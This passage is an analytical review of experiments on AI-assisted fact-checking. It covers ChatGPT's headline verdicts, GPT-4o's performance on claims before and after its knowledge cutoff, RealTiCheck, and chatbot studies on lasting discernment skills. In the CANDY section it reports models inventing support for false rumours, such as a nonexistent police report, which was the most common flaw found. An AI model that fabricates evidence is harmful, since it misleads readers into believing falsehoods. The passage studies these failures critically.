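| Headlines | ChatGPT's answer | Number | Change in the share who believed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 points |

People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure. They may have read "It is possible that…" as mild support. ChatGPT misjudged four true headlines, a fifth of the true ones, which lowered discernment by about 0.2 × 12.8 = 2.6 points. Its two uncertain answers lowered discernment by another 0.1 × 9.1 = 0.9 points. These six headlines account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop, and the correct verdicts on the other headlines did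 not make up for it.

Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely because readers believed more of the true headlines. Their belief in the false ones hardly changed. These readers lacked confirmation of true news, and ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of 20 true headlines. The comparison does not show that people trust human fact-checkers more than AI, because the human checks were all correct, opened by stating plainly whether the claim was true or false, and described the publisher's reputation. DeVerna and colleagues also collected that group's answers a year after the others.

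Identifying 90% of false headlines is even less useful where most news is true. If one headline in ten were false and ChatGPT performed as it did in this experiment, two thirds of the headlines it labeled false would actually be true.

Letting people choose when to see a verdict did not solve the problem. About half of the people given the choice opened the answers for most headlines, and the rest opened only a few. When ChatGPT had correctly labeled a headline false, people who opened its answer were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who did not. The answer may not have caused the belief, because people chose whether to open it. Some may have wanted support for a headline they already believed and ignored the answer when it contradicted the headline.

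### Claims newer than the model

The true headlines were more recent than the false ones, which may be why ChatGPT was unsure about so many of the true ones. DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem". A model's training data end at a date called its knowledge cutoff.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CANDY*, tested how much GPT-4o and web search helped people judge claims from before and after November 2023, the model's knowledge cutoff. They gave 48 people in China 140 claims to judge, half from each period. The participants' education ranged from elementary school to a master's programme. Twelve people worked alone, twelve used the search engine Baidu, twelve used GPT-4o, and twelve used a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. The table averages results across the four levels of education.

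| Who judged the claims | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| People with web search | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| People with GPT-4o | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| People with GPT-4o and web retrieval | 84.5% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o alone | 78% | 71% |

Every kind of help raised accuracy by about ten points or more. GPT-4o's advantage over a search engine was 4.5 points on the older claims and less than one point on the newer ones. Guo and colleagues write that people with the model consistently did better than people with web search, but in their results master's students did not on the older claims, and undergraduates did not on the newer ones. Each combination of education level and type of help had only three people, so neither these exceptions nor the small differences mean much.

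People with GPT-4o were more accurate than the model alone, a result called complementarity. The model was wrong on 29% of the newer claims, so even if people accepted every correct answer, they must have rejected about a quarter of the wrong ones to reach 78.4% accuracy. If they also rejected some correct answers, they must have caught more of the wrong ones. The paper does not report people's accuracy on the model's errors separately, so it is unclear whether they caught more or fewer of those errors than they would have alone.

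Those errors could be persuasive. One false rumour was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. One model labelled this as not a rumour and cited a police report and local government confirmation, neither of which existed. Guo and colleagues sorted 4,891 flawed explanations from 11 models by type. Invented support of this kind was the most common, with 1,703 cases. When the researchers took claims that had caused errors before and rephrased them as questions, GPT-4o's rate of invention fell to 14%. A reader who asks whether a crime happened may therefore be less likely to get invented evidence than one who pastes in the rumour as a statement.

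Web search gives a model newer information but also introduces errors. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) is the study here most relevant to generated text, because models wrote the reports as well as checking them. In one comparison of 188 claims, search reduced the number the checking model left unassessed from 88 to 30, but wrong verdicts rose from 3 to 8.

Professional fact-checkers often work on claims that are only hours old, when little evidence may be available. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a system for checking such claims. It searches news sources for text related to a claim, uses a language model to decide whether each piece of evidence supports the claim, and combines the results. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 claims less than 24 hours old, using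 the evidence available at the time. The researchers then compared the fact-checkers' verdicts with the system's.

RealTiCheck labels a claim "supported" if a large enough share of the evidence supports it. With the threshold set at 75%, the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of its "supported" verdicts. A threshold of 25% gave a better balance between avoiding wrong "supported" verdicts and identifying the claims that deserved one. The system scored 0.83 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the two, and 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous.

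These figures measure agreement between the system and professionals. They do not show whether the professionals would have worked faster or more accurately with the system's help, or what they would have done when it was wrong. Agreement is also an uncertain standard for news this recent, because later reporting can overturn a verdict that was reasonable at the time. Readers might also take "not supported" to mean "false", when it may only mean that nobody has reported the story yet.

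### Four weeks with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, tested people before, during and after they used a chatbot. The researchers work at the MIT Media Lab. Each item was a news photograph with a caption, and the fake ones were AI-generated. Sixty-seven people completed three sessions, at the start of the study and after two and four weeks:

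1. They judged four items, two real and two fake, without help.
2. They discussed the same four items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which could search Google and examine the images. It tried to persuade people who were wrong and encouraged those who were right.
3. They judged the four items again.
4. They judged four new items without help. Later sessions also repeated two old items, which the researchers left out of this test.

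| Comparison | Change in accuracy | *p* value |
|---|---|---|
| After discussing an item, compared with before (average of three sessions) | +21.3 points | Not given for the average |
| Unaided at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points | 0.127 |
| Unaided at the end of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points | < 0.001 |

The 21-point gain comes from a nearly ideal chatbot, since the researchers had run it on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. With those six included, the gain would probably have been smaller. People who began with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and people who began with the right one kept it in 99%.

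The 15-point fall came almost entirely from fake items, where accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items barely changed. A general shift toward belief does not fully explain the result, because people who had only become more willing to call everything real should have improved on the real items.

The fall compares two tests that people took just after using the chatbot, one in the first session and one in the last. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, which publicised the study in June 2026, describes it instead as a comparison with people's performance before the study started. The tests at the start of the sessions are closer to what the article describes, and they showed a fall of 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a gain of 1.7.

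### Possible reasons for the decline

Rani and colleagues suggest that people became less vigilant because they came to trust the chatbot to do the checking. This fits their analysis of the conversations, in which the share of people's messages with signs of agreement rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while the share with signs of independent thinking stayed at around 7%. The measure is crude, because the researchers counted these signs by matching keywords such as "you're right" and "I think". People also had good reason to agree more as they learned that the chatbot was usually right.

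Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no control group that judged the same kinds of item for four weeks without AI. Such a group might also have declined, or it might have improved, as Google DeepMind's returning raters did. Without one, the study cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of taking part three times.

Boredom or tiredness could produce similar results. The end-of-session test came after four conversations in a session of about 40 minutes, and by the third session people may have hurried through it. Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause, and they take the smaller decline at the start of sessions as a sign that people partly recovered in between. But the declines were 7.7 points every two weeks at the end of sessions and 3.5 at the start, each with a standard error of 2.2. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the difference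 of 4.2 points has a standard error of about 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

The items may also have become harder. The researchers drew them at random and balanced real and fake ones, but do not report matching them for difficulty. They divided 49 items among the three sessions, so each would have had about 16, with only about eight fakes. A few unusually convincing fakes in the last set could have lowered everyone's accuracy on fake items without affecting accuracy on real ones. The statistical model allowed for differences between people but, as described, not between items, so the small *p* value does not rule this out.

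Participants' accounts of their own progress are hard to interpret. Rani and colleagues classify 18 participants as having grown more confident in the AI and what it taught them, and contrast this with the decline in accuracy. But the decline is an average over all 67 participants, so it does not show that these 18 got worse. The researchers classify another 14 as having become dependent on the chatbot. The paper quotes one participant's remark about being "fairly passive" as an example of both this group and people who grew more sceptical of AI, so the categories are not clearly separate.

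Other research makes a loss of skill plausible. Rani and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding growths without it. That study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed. The MIT result justifies a controlled experiment, but it does not show that chatbots weaken people's ability to detect false news.

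### A randomised test in three countries

Rani and colleagues also looked for conversational strategies linked to better judgment afterwards. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better on later fake items without help (a correlation of 0.29, *p* = 0.047). But the researchers examined up to 21 strategies, so one result this strong could easily arise by chance. Another team directly tested guiding questions, which resemble the critical questions in office software.

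Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, ran an experiment in the United States, India and Singapore. They use "metalearning" to mean learning a method of checking that also works on new claims. The false items were real photographs with misleading captions. One showed a parade for the president in an Amish community in Ohio in 2020, with a caption about Amish voters registering in Pennsylvania in 2024.

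The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One saw no fact-checks, one saw links to sources, one read an explanation, and one talked to a chatbot that asked about the picture, caption, source and evidence before giving its conclusion. About a week later, participants judged more items without help.

Immediately afterwards, people who had used the chatbot scored 3.27 for discernment on a five-point scale, compared with 3.21 for people without fact-checks. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.023) but very small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Links and written explanations did not significantly improve discernment. All three kinds of help made people slightly less willing to share false claims, and the links worked about as well as the chatbot.

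A week later, the chatbot group's score had fallen by 0.10 relative to the group without fact-checks (*p* = 0.09). The corresponding changes for links and written explanations were close to zero. Since the chatbot group had started about 0.06 ahead, it would have ended about 0.04 behind. That estimate is rough because only some participants returned, and the gap is too small to distinguish from no difference. The simplest reading is that the chatbot's small benefit disappeared, and there is only weak evidence that using it left people worse off than never using it.

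Jaidka and colleagues argue for a real decline, partly because of stronger results within individual countries. In India, the chatbot group fell by 0.53 relative to the control group when the baseline was only the last false item from the first session (*p* < 0.001), but by 0.16 when it was the average of all that session's items (*p* = 0.075). In Singapore, the decline was clear only on claims that people had seen before, and the United States showed no consistent effect. The researchers made many comparisons like these, and they found no evidence of differences between countries when they tested for them (*p* = 0.77). The Indian result is worth trying to replicate, but it should not count for more than the pooled one.

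The researchers say their study replicates the direction of the MIT result. Unlike the MIT study, it had a control group, but it tested only one session, with a different chatbot and different items. A single session can show whether a lesson lasts a week, but not whether a month of regular use makes people dependent. Both studies are consistent with the more modest conclusion that talking to a fact-checking chatbot did not teach people to check claims by themselves.

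The conversations suggest one reason. In the exchange about the Amish parade, the chatbot pointed out that the picture came from a different state and year and asked why the claim might be inaccurate. The participant answered only that many people had given a lot of information. The chatbot then supplied the conclusion, as it did for everyone. People could learn the verdict without doing any of the reasoning, even though the chatbot had asked questions at every step.

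Jaidka and colleagues propose a chatbot that demonstrates the whole method once and then leaves more of the steps to the user over several claims. People often teach practical skills this way, but neither study tested the approach. Lasting improvement is also hard to achieve without AI. The researchers cite an hour of in-person media training in India that did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation.

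### When a loss of skill would matter

Someone who always has a reliable assistant may not need to judge claims alone, just as someone with a calculator seldom needs long division. Suppose that the MIT figures were real, lasting effects of the chatbot, and let *u* be the share of claims that a person checks with it. The average change in accuracy would be

21.3*u* − 15.3(1 − *u*),

which is positive when *u* is above about 42%. With the smaller fall of 6.8 points from the start of the sessions, the limit is about 24%. Frequent users would come out ahead on average despite a considerable loss of unaided skill.

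The calculation assumes that the chatbot is always right, as it was on the items in that study. When a chatbot is wrong, only the reader's own judgment can catch the error, so a less vigilant reader would also miss more of its mistakes. In the Chinese study, GPT-4o was wrong more often on newer claims (29%) than on older ones (22%), and a search cannot find reports that nobody has written yet. Readers would therefore need their own skill most on breaking news, when they also have the least evidence.
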